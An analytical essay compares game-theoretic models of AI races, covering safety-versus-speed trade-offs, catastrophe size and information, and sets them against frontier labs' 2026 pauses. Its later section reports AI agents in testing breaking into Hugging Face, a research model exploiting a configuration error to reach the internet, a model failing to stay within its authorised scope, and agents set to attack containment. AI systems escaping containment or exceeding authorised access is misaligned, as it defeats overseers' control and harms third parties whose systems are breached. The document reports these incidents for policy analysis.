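Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a less hopeful model, developed by Robert Trager and others. It assumes that a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earn more from it. When safety becomes cheaper, a company can therefore spend the saving on performance, much as a driver with a seatbelt might drive faster. Competition strengthens this temptation and can cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough in safety. But if companies are already so reckless that more performance would be prohibitively expensive,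 they have nothing to spend the saving on, and cheaper safety always reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most where companies care least about safety.

Some safety work also improves capability. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably, for example, probably makes it both safer and more useful. The 2013 model excludes such work because it assumes that every unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Teams would do this work anyway in order to win, so the race would discourage only the precautions that slow a team down. If complete safety raised the score, each team would choose it out of self-interest and the dilemma would disappear. However, safety work that improves capability could also bring dangerous systems sooner, which the model cannot show because it does not represent time. More recent models do, such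 as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms choose a speed at every date.

Enmity (e) seems more likely than μ to survive a jump, because it partly reflects how states feel about each other, and those feelings may last. But e also depends on an estimate of what the technology does, so a jump may still change it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that enmity can be high because two states are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would threaten a state's security. They expect little corner-cutting in a race for a slightly better fighter jet, even between bitter rivals. A technology that could disarm an opponent would raise e even between states that get along fairly well.

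Bova and colleagues show how an agreement could lower e. Under a windfall clause, companies pledge in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose e is 0.8, each company pledges half the prize, and each regards the donated money as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, the effective enmity falls to 0.5. With two companies, μ = 1 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 0.59 to 0.42. The companies have to believe that the winner will pay, though, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A larger jump in capability makes such disruption more likely.

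The number of teams could also rise or fall. Cheap automated researchers might let newcomers enter the race, or the cost of computing might leave only two or three teams in it. In Gan's model, more laboratories make each one race harder, if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on their number. In the 2013 model with private information, more teams make the race safer if μ is large enough. So even with an accurate forecast of n, a government couldn't work out whether to encourage mergers unless it also knew μ and what the teams could see of each other.

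### Luck and information

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a lottery that favours the better performer. They consider two states, and if k₁ and k₂ are their scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula only, e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m goes to infinity, luck stops affecting who wins, and the result is the 2013 model.

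Luck makes states more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. With no information or private information, the risk always rises with m, unless the risk is zero. With public information, the relation is slightly less regular, but the risk is still higher in a race without luck than in one decided almost entirely by luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why public information can help or harm. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little need to hurry. States that learn they are nearly level cut safety drastically. When m falls, nearly level states quickly become more careful, because a small lead no longer decides much. Under secrecy, a weak state never finds out that it has almost no chance, so it keeps taking risks. For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than secrecy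 when m is below 6 and more dangerous just above 6. At the same values of μ and e, the 2013 model gives a risk of about 0.495 in both cases, so the difference almost vanishes when luck plays no part.

They also give historical examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration between close rivals, and it started a race into space. These examples fit the model and show that the two effects are plausible, but they do not test how strong the effects are. There is only one example for each combination of secrecy and closeness, and the missile race was mainly a build-up of weapons rather than a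 case of neglected safety precautions.

A discontinuity could change m in the middle of a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and about how long it would take. The United States spent heavily on speed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think it spent less on safety relative to performance.

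If an unexpected breakthrough shows everyone a workable route to advanced AI, m could rise suddenly in the same way. The safer policy might then switch from openness about capabilities to secrecy within a couple of months. The conditional result would still hold after the jump, but a disclosure law based on it might have to be reversed. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat m as constant and known to both states, and leave for future work the case where it changes during the race.

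They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness counts as much as the winner's, each state bears less of the danger it creates and takes less care. With no information and e = 1, a state that would have chosen less than complete safety now chooses half as much safety as before. If one laboratory jumps far ahead in capability, its rivals' systems may be too weak to cause a disaster, and the 2013 assumption would then be roughly correct. If several laboratories make the jump within weeks of each other, the 2013 formulas understate the risk.

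### Developers who imitate instead of calculating

So far, every team has worked out its best reply to the others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To regulate or not*, instead used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well. They simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. A careful developer pays for precautions and needs W rounds to finish. A reckless one works v times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. In each round the two share a small benefit in proportion to their speeds, but a reckless developer may lose that round's benefit if someone detects its recklessness. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, B.

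When W is small, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. The average payoffs, in units of B/W, are approximately as follows.

| Developer | Against a careful rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | ½ | 0 |
| Reckless | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

A population of careful developers earns more than a population of reckless ones if ½ is larger than (1 − p)v/2, which means that p is above 1 − 1/v. Imitation favours care only if p is higher still. The careful row of the payoff table must have the larger sum, so ½ has to be larger than (1 − p) × 3v/2, which means that p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If reckless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the chance of a setback is between them, developers would earn more if all were careful, but recklessness spreads. In a simulation with p = 0.6, reckless developers dominated the population.

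Han and colleagues therefore get a dilemma without assuming that anyone calculates an equilibrium, which is some evidence that the danger in the 2013 model doesn't depend on unusually rational teams. The dilemma also arises in more cases as the number of developers grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless developer who wins. This agrees with the 2013 results for no information and public information, but not with the result for private information at high μ.

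Han and colleagues' advice depends heavily on the length of the race. In their simulations, B is 10,000 and the benefit per round is 4. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, so speed matters most. If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and careful developers usually prevail. Individual and collective interests can still conflict in a long race, but in some cases where setbacks are unlikely, the population would earn more if its members took more risks. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should restrain risk-taking in a short race where individual and collective interests conflict, but may need to encourage it in a long one.

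"Racing to the Precipice" measures welfare as the developers' average payoff, so its advice to encourage risk is much weaker if a disaster would mainly harm other people. Even if the advice is right for a long race, a jump in capability that shortens the race could make it harmful. The regulator would have to notice the change in W, and would need new values of v and p to know whether the short race had a dilemma.

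Imitation may also poorly describe what happens after a jump. The results of Han and colleagues describe how often each behaviour occurs in the long run, after many races in which developers copy those who did well. If the first team to build advanced AI ends the race for everyone, the losers have no later race in which to copy the winner.

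## Whether a larger shared catastrophe stops a race

Recent models of AI rivalry give mixed support to the common expectation that rivals will slow down if the disaster they risk is bad enough. In one model, a worse disaster has no effect on when the players act. In others it makes restraint possible, and in some it eventually makes permanent racing irrational. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, several of which concern what the technology will be like.

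### When the rival races anyway

Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries in which the first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A careful country beats an accelerating rival with probability x. If the shared loss c exceeds (½ − x)(A − B), the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which both countries can hold back if they trust each other.

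But no catastrophe, however large, removes the equilibrium where both accelerate. If Country 2 is accelerating, Country 1 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c at the baseline pace and ½A + ½B − c if it accelerates too. Both payoffs include the cost c, so accelerating is better by (½ − x)(A − B) regardless of how large c is.

A larger c does reduce the trust the countries need. A country should stay at baseline if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability above (½ − x)(A − B)/c. With the earlier values (A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼), this threshold is 67 percent when c is 3, 10 percent when c is 20 and 1 percent when c is 200. A government that feared an enormous catastrophe would hold back unless it was nearly certain that its rival would not. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much emphasis on ways for the United States and China to verify each other's pace.

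The cost drops out because the model assumes that one accelerating country causes the whole cost and a second adds nothing, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the cost is instead 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 4 − 3 = 1 at baseline and 6 − 6 = 0 if it accelerates. Baseline is also better against a careful rival (6 rather than 5), so the only equilibrium is for both countries to hold back. In general, both hold back when each accelerating country adds more than (½ − x)(A − B) to the cost, so the result depends on how much of the catastrophe a country can avert by its own restraint.

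In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, restraint always averts some of the danger. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

In their model, each of two countries either pauses, taking every precaution, or races. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's capability but creates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that country wins. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. The more capable country usually wins, and a parameter σ determines how often it doesn't. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, and both get −C if there is a catastrophe.

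Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Outcome | What the countries do | C if they are level | C if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
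| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Here a large enough catastrophe stops the race, even without trust. Suppose the countries are level and the rival is racing. If a country races too, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If it pauses, it still wins 18 percent of the time, and its victory is safe, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12 percent. The country gives up most of its chance of winning for this small reduction, so the catastrophe must be almost nine times as bad as victory is good for pausing to be worthwhile. The 2013 model has the same property, because making a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good is equivalent there to lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1.

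These thresholds are sensitive to luck. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for level countries falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one country always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how often the less capable country gets lucky. A breakthrough could change σ suddenly, just as it could change the decisiveness of the race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A lower σ would probably make racing more attractive.

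The model also overstates the appeal of a moratorium, because it assumes that one country still safely builds superintelligence when both pause. A real moratorium would delay or cancel that prize, which gives a country more reason to leave.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but it doesn't show whether C is near 1 or near 9. C also measures the catastrophe relative to the prize. If a jump in capability made both ten times as large, C would stay the same and the countries would behave as before. In the RAND game, too, c matters only relative to A − B.

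### Why the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the game ends as soon as one of them does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning it does what its developer wants, and creates a value of V. The player who didn't deploy gets a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be almost nothing. If the system is not aligned, both players lose D. The expected payoffs are

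leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D is in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this threshold.

Let S be 0, π be ½, I be 10 and V be 60.

| Cost of catastrophe D | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading |
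|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 20 |

Both players expect a loss, yet each still prefers to deploy first. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which players deploy even though the leader expects a loss. It runs from 20 to 120 when D is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000. Tan stresses that the region widens as the catastrophe grows. Because the lower limit stays at 20, a larger catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, but more of the deployments that would happen anyway are expected to do harm.

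Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If both sides can retaliate, a state that waits is safe, so the harm from war counts only against attacking. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter attack. With the numbers above, a state would attack only if victory were worth more than 120 when D is 100, or more than 1,020 when D is 1,000.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains the suicide region in plain language, but adds that states will race because they see certain defeat as worse than a likely catastrophe. Tan's equations don't require that preference. A follower whose rival builds an aligned system gets 0, which is far better than losing D. The players in Tan's model deploy because waiting would not make a catastrophe less likely.

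Waiting does not change the danger because Tan sets the follower's payoff on the assumption that the rival deploys at that same moment. He defends this by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. But his game has no outcome where neither player deploys. Suppose we add one, worth 0 to each player, and assume that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. The table lists Player 1's payoff first and keeps D at 100.

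| D = 100 | Player 2: wait | Player 2: deploy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: wait** | 0, 0 | −50, −30 |
| **Player 1: deploy** | −30, −50 | −40, −40 |

This is a stag hunt, in which a player does best to match its rival, so deploying is still the better reply if the rival deploys. A player should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to wait. When D is 1,000, that threshold falls to 2 percent. So the size of the catastrophe matters again once a player thinks its rival might wait.

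The size of the catastrophe also matters if the rival would deploy a little later. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose a year of research would raise it from ½ to ¾, and the rival plans to deploy in a year. With D at 100, a player who waits expects to lose 25, while a player who deploys today expects to lose 30. With D at 1,000, the expected losses are 250 and 480. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if each player believes the other is about to deploy. Players who believe this will both deploy, confirming the belief, so Tan has found a real trap, but it is one of two possible equilibria rather than the inevitable end of a race.

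A larger catastrophe makes the race worse when a player thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Such a player gains D × (π_self − π_rival) by deploying first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With a difference of ten percentage points and D at 100, the premium is 10, and the value at which the player deploys falls from 20 to 0. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all presented their companies as safer alternatives to others. Among players who reason this way, those most worried about a catastrophe would have the most reason to hurry. Conversely, a player who thought its rival was ten points safer would deploy only at values above 40 when D is 100, and above 220 when D is 1,000. If two players each claim to be safer, at least one must be wrong, but both would act on the belief.

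Tan also expects a "warning shot", an AI disaster that humanity survives, to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. In his model, an accident that raises everyone's estimate of D changes nothing unless there is a saviour premium, in which case it speeds up deployment. But an accident would presumably also lower the players' estimates of π. If π fell from ½ to ¼, the threshold would double from 20 to 40, so even in his model the race would slow somewhat. In Roussel and colleagues' model it would slow more, because the accident would raise C. The reaction to a serious accident would therefore be some evidence about which model is closer to the truth.

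Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead of the danger. A regulator could require developers to deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. This penalty falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. To make a player as cautious as a planner who cared about both players, it would have to equal 2D, and Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 45 percent of V when D is 100, and nearly half when D is 1,000. At exactly half, neither player gains anything by being first. Sharing the prize is more practical than the deposit if the loser can trust the winner to pay.

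### Firms that can change speed

In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In this model nobody wins the race. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress.

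A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate λ is then the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases, where α is larger than β. Racing means increasing capability at speed 1, and pacing means increasing it in step with the threshold.

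Suppose that the firms start level on the threshold, that the hazard above it is constant, and that firms discount future profits at rate r. As multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the values of pacing together and racing together forever are

pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

If α − β is 0.1, g is 0.5 and r is 0.15, pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02 a year and 6.7 at 0.10, and it equals pacing at 0.05. If safety work speeds up so that g is 0.8, pacing is worth 14.3 and the break-even hazard falls to 0.02.

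This compares what the firms earn if they act together. To determine what each will do alone, we also need α itself. Let α be 0.16 and β be 0.06, with g back at 0.5.

| Hazard λ | Pacing together | Racing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05. Below it, a firm does better by leaving any pacing arrangement to race. Its rival can't get ahead of it, so it earns at least as much as if both raced, which is more than pacing would give. Permanent pacing therefore can't be an equilibrium.

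The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.08. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, on the safety threshold, and its rival always races. The firm can avoid the hazard by slowing to speed g for a while, because the more advanced firm alone determines the danger. Its own capability then grows more slowly, which reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress is the same either way, so β doesn't matter. Above 0.08, the leader prefers to slow down, and racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

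So in this model a greater danger first makes restraint possible and then rules out racing everywhere. The table covers only equilibria in which firms respond to present capabilities and the safety threshold, not to past conduct. If firms can also respond to past conduct, the threat of racing forever after a breach sustains pacing whenever the hazard is at or below the upper cutoff and pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

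But even a high hazard may not restrain firms that are already far past the threshold. Their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so pausing becomes safe only when safety work has caught up. With a hazard of 0.10, level firms will wait if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed development past the threshold, a gap that safety work takes about 3.2 years to close. If the gap is larger, they keep racing. A sudden jump in capability could create such a gap, and firms that had been pacing would start to race, even though the hazard above the threshold had not changed.

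A jump could also change how fast firms develop and how fast safety work advances. If it doubled the firms' top speed while safety work continued at its old pace, racing and pacing together would be equally valuable at a hazard of 0.15 instead of 0.05. Faster safety work would lower that level, but when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, some hazards still permit racing even if safety work advances almost as fast as firms can develop.

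Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the new system after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival finds out, and the rival can never fully close that lead. With a hazard of 0.06, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is at most about 3.9 years, but with a hazard of 0.051, the limit falls to about four months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible with any lag, but racing together is also possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a weaker test of equilibrium here, which doesn't require the plan to be sensible after every possible surprise.

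*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when a firm that stops can never restart. In this version, the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from having it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race always ends before the hazard grows far beyond the commercial gain from continuing. With the same α and β, and a hazard that rises by two percentage points with each year of development, the leading firm stops after eight years, when the hazard reaches 0.16. If the hazard rises twice as fast, it stops after four years. Two firms that decided together would stop sooner, after five years in the first case and two and a half in the second.

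If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while moderate suspicion makes both an immediate stop and a race to disaster possible. Faster detection can even do harm at first, because it tempts a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

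Public statements fit the idea that the firms mainly need assurance. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. These statements don't bind either company, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

### Which assumptions are about technology

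A player holds back when the danger it can avert by its own restraint outweighs what it gives up. All of the results depend on this comparison. It still holds after a jump in capability because it follows from the players' wish to do well, but the technology determines many of its inputs.

| Model | What one player averts by holding back | Effect of a larger catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing, if the rival accelerates | Makes mutual restraint possible |
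| Roussel and colleagues | Part of the danger, because the careful player may win | Eventually makes both pause |
| Tan | Nothing | None, if both are equally safe |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | All of it, while the player is ahead | Eventually rules out racing everywhere |

The middle column mostly describes the technology. A laboratory that jumped far ahead alone might be in the position of the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because only its system could cause a disaster. If several laboratories made the same jump within weeks of each other, the situation would be closer to Tan's model, and their shared fear of catastrophe might not restrain any of them.

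The loser's share depends on both technology and choice. Tan assumes that it is close to zero because he expects the first AGI to dominate every field, from automated research to weapons. Nobody has built such a system, so this is only a forecast. Even if it is correct, a windfall clause could raise the loser's share, and waiting might then be worthwhile even for a small reduction in danger.

A player can reverse some actions but not others. A company can pause training and resume it later, as some did in 2026, but it can't recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Tan treats deployment as a single moment, which reasonably describes a system that would take control of events as soon as it was running, but poorly describes a product that a company releases in stages and can withdraw. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh differ over whether a system that already exists remains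 dangerous while its developer pauses. Settling that requires knowledge of the system itself, which developers may not have until after the jump.

How much rivals can see of each other depends more on institutions than the other assumptions do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the firms to report on AI systems before deployment. Firms could agree to this whatever the systems were like. But the speed of development still affects how quickly evaluators must report. If development sped up fivefold, as in Gan's scenario, and safety work sped up equally, a six-month reporting lag would hide a lead five times as large. If safety work didn't keep up, the hidden lead would be even larger.

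## The frontier laboratories in 2026

The race models differ on when competitors hold back. Until 2026, the leading laboratories had rarely slowed down in public. Then, within ten months, Anthropic weakened a pledge to pause, OpenAI twice paused training of its latest models, and the heads of both companies asked for limits on their own industry. Some of this conduct is what a race model would predict, but some looks like the opposite.

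### What the laboratories did

The version of Anthropic's safety policy in force from 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues well. In that model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more care the larger its lead over the second team.

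In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the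 AI Frontier?* (2026), Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, but without any formal agreement to slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

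Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its own containment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause had lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

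On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay.

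Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases give no sign that Google slowed down because Anthropic did, though releases don't show how fast a company is developing its next system.

### Why they paused

OpenAI's two pauses are best explained as responses to incidents. Each followed an escape by the company's own agents, and the second ended when engineers had repaired the containment, without any promise from a rival. A company worried about lawsuits, customers and regulators would have done much the same. Siegler mentions that the White House was already planning in August to vet frontier models before their wide release.

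Tan predicted that an AI disaster short of ruin would hardly slow a race unless governments changed the payoffs. The break-in at Hugging Face was a very mild version of such a disaster, and OpenAI did slow down after it. This is weak evidence against Tan's prediction. But a two-week pause nearly fits the prediction, and his model concerns companies about to deploy AGI, which OpenAI probably was not.

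Anthropic's delay needs another explanation, since Amodei said that no incident had caused it. The danger may have become visible enough to make restraint an equilibrium, but the timing of the laboratories' releases is some evidence against this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that are level with each other pause when they are not too far above the safety threshold, so under this explanation the laboratories should have paused at about the same time. Instead, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google released its Gemini models while Anthropic was preparing to wait. These releases don't rule out joint pacing, because a company can release one model while slowing work on the next, but joint pacing should have left clearer evidence.

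Short pauses may also do little to reduce a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If three laboratories are level and one falls behind by 11 days, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 32.7 percent. A delay of six weeks would lower it to 31.1 percent, and a year to 17 percent. Gan chose the factor to fit a scenario, so these figures only illustrate how small the loss might be.

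Amodei thinks the loss is larger. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he also wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But the journalist Reed Albergotti thinks slowing down benefits the laboratories, because each stronger model costs far more than the last. UA.News reports his view and adds that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, since Anthropic joined a major stock index the same day and index funds had to buy the shares.

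Outsiders also can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best confirmation is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, where the company said it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this sceptical blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

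The pauses refute the claim that a laboratory will never stop while its rivals continue, but they don't refute the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. In the version by Abraham and colleagues, a country that slows down alone always does worse than one that accelerates, but each country chooses one pace for the whole race. A company that pauses for 11 days and trains at full speed for the rest of the year has spent 97 percent of the year racing. To refute the model, a laboratory would have to hold back for much longer, at a loss that outsiders could see, while its rivals went ahead.

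### What the laboratories ask for

Calls for regulation are weaker evidence than pauses. In a prisoner's dilemma both sides would prefer mutual restraint, so a company can race at full speed while sincerely asking the government to slow everyone down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want shared standards partly so that a careful company doesn't lose to a careless one.

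A company might also ask for regulation to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes this charge against Amodei in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He says large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small companies can't. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of the objection, but he would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins.

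Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, four to six times as long as the voluntary one. Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, and Anthropic may lengthen them, but competitive pressure would produce the same pattern of a voluntary wait shorter than the proposed legal one.

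### When more resources make a race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Safety delays the firm's AGI but makes it less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger part of it on speed, so AGI becomes more dangerous.

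The number of firms also determines whether a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical number, it expects a loss but still races. In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's players deploy for the same reason.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical size, extra computing power or money can make AGI safer, because firms that expect to gain from AGI have a reason to spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that wanted to cap computing power would therefore need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number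 of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Automated researchers would presumably act like a large increase in every firm's resources. The model then implies that AGI would arrive sooner, but it doesn't determine whether AGI would be safer. The cutoff could also move, since it must depend on how valuable AGI is and how hard it is to make safe.

Nobody has measured the cutoff for the real industry. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, so by his account the companies are below the cutoff. But according to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

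More hopefully, the model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A public project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Anthropic's founders hoped for something like this when they entered the race to set an example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which induces others to race. In the model, too, a careful entrant helps only if its caution outweighs the competitive pressure it adds.

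### Two kinds of danger

Gan examines a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period a catastrophe can arise in two ways. State hazard comes from using a model that already exists. It depends on how capable the model is, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger one, which may turn out to have unexpected properties, and it adds up with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both. The hazard rate at any moment is

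λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts both hazards to about 36 percent of what they would have been.

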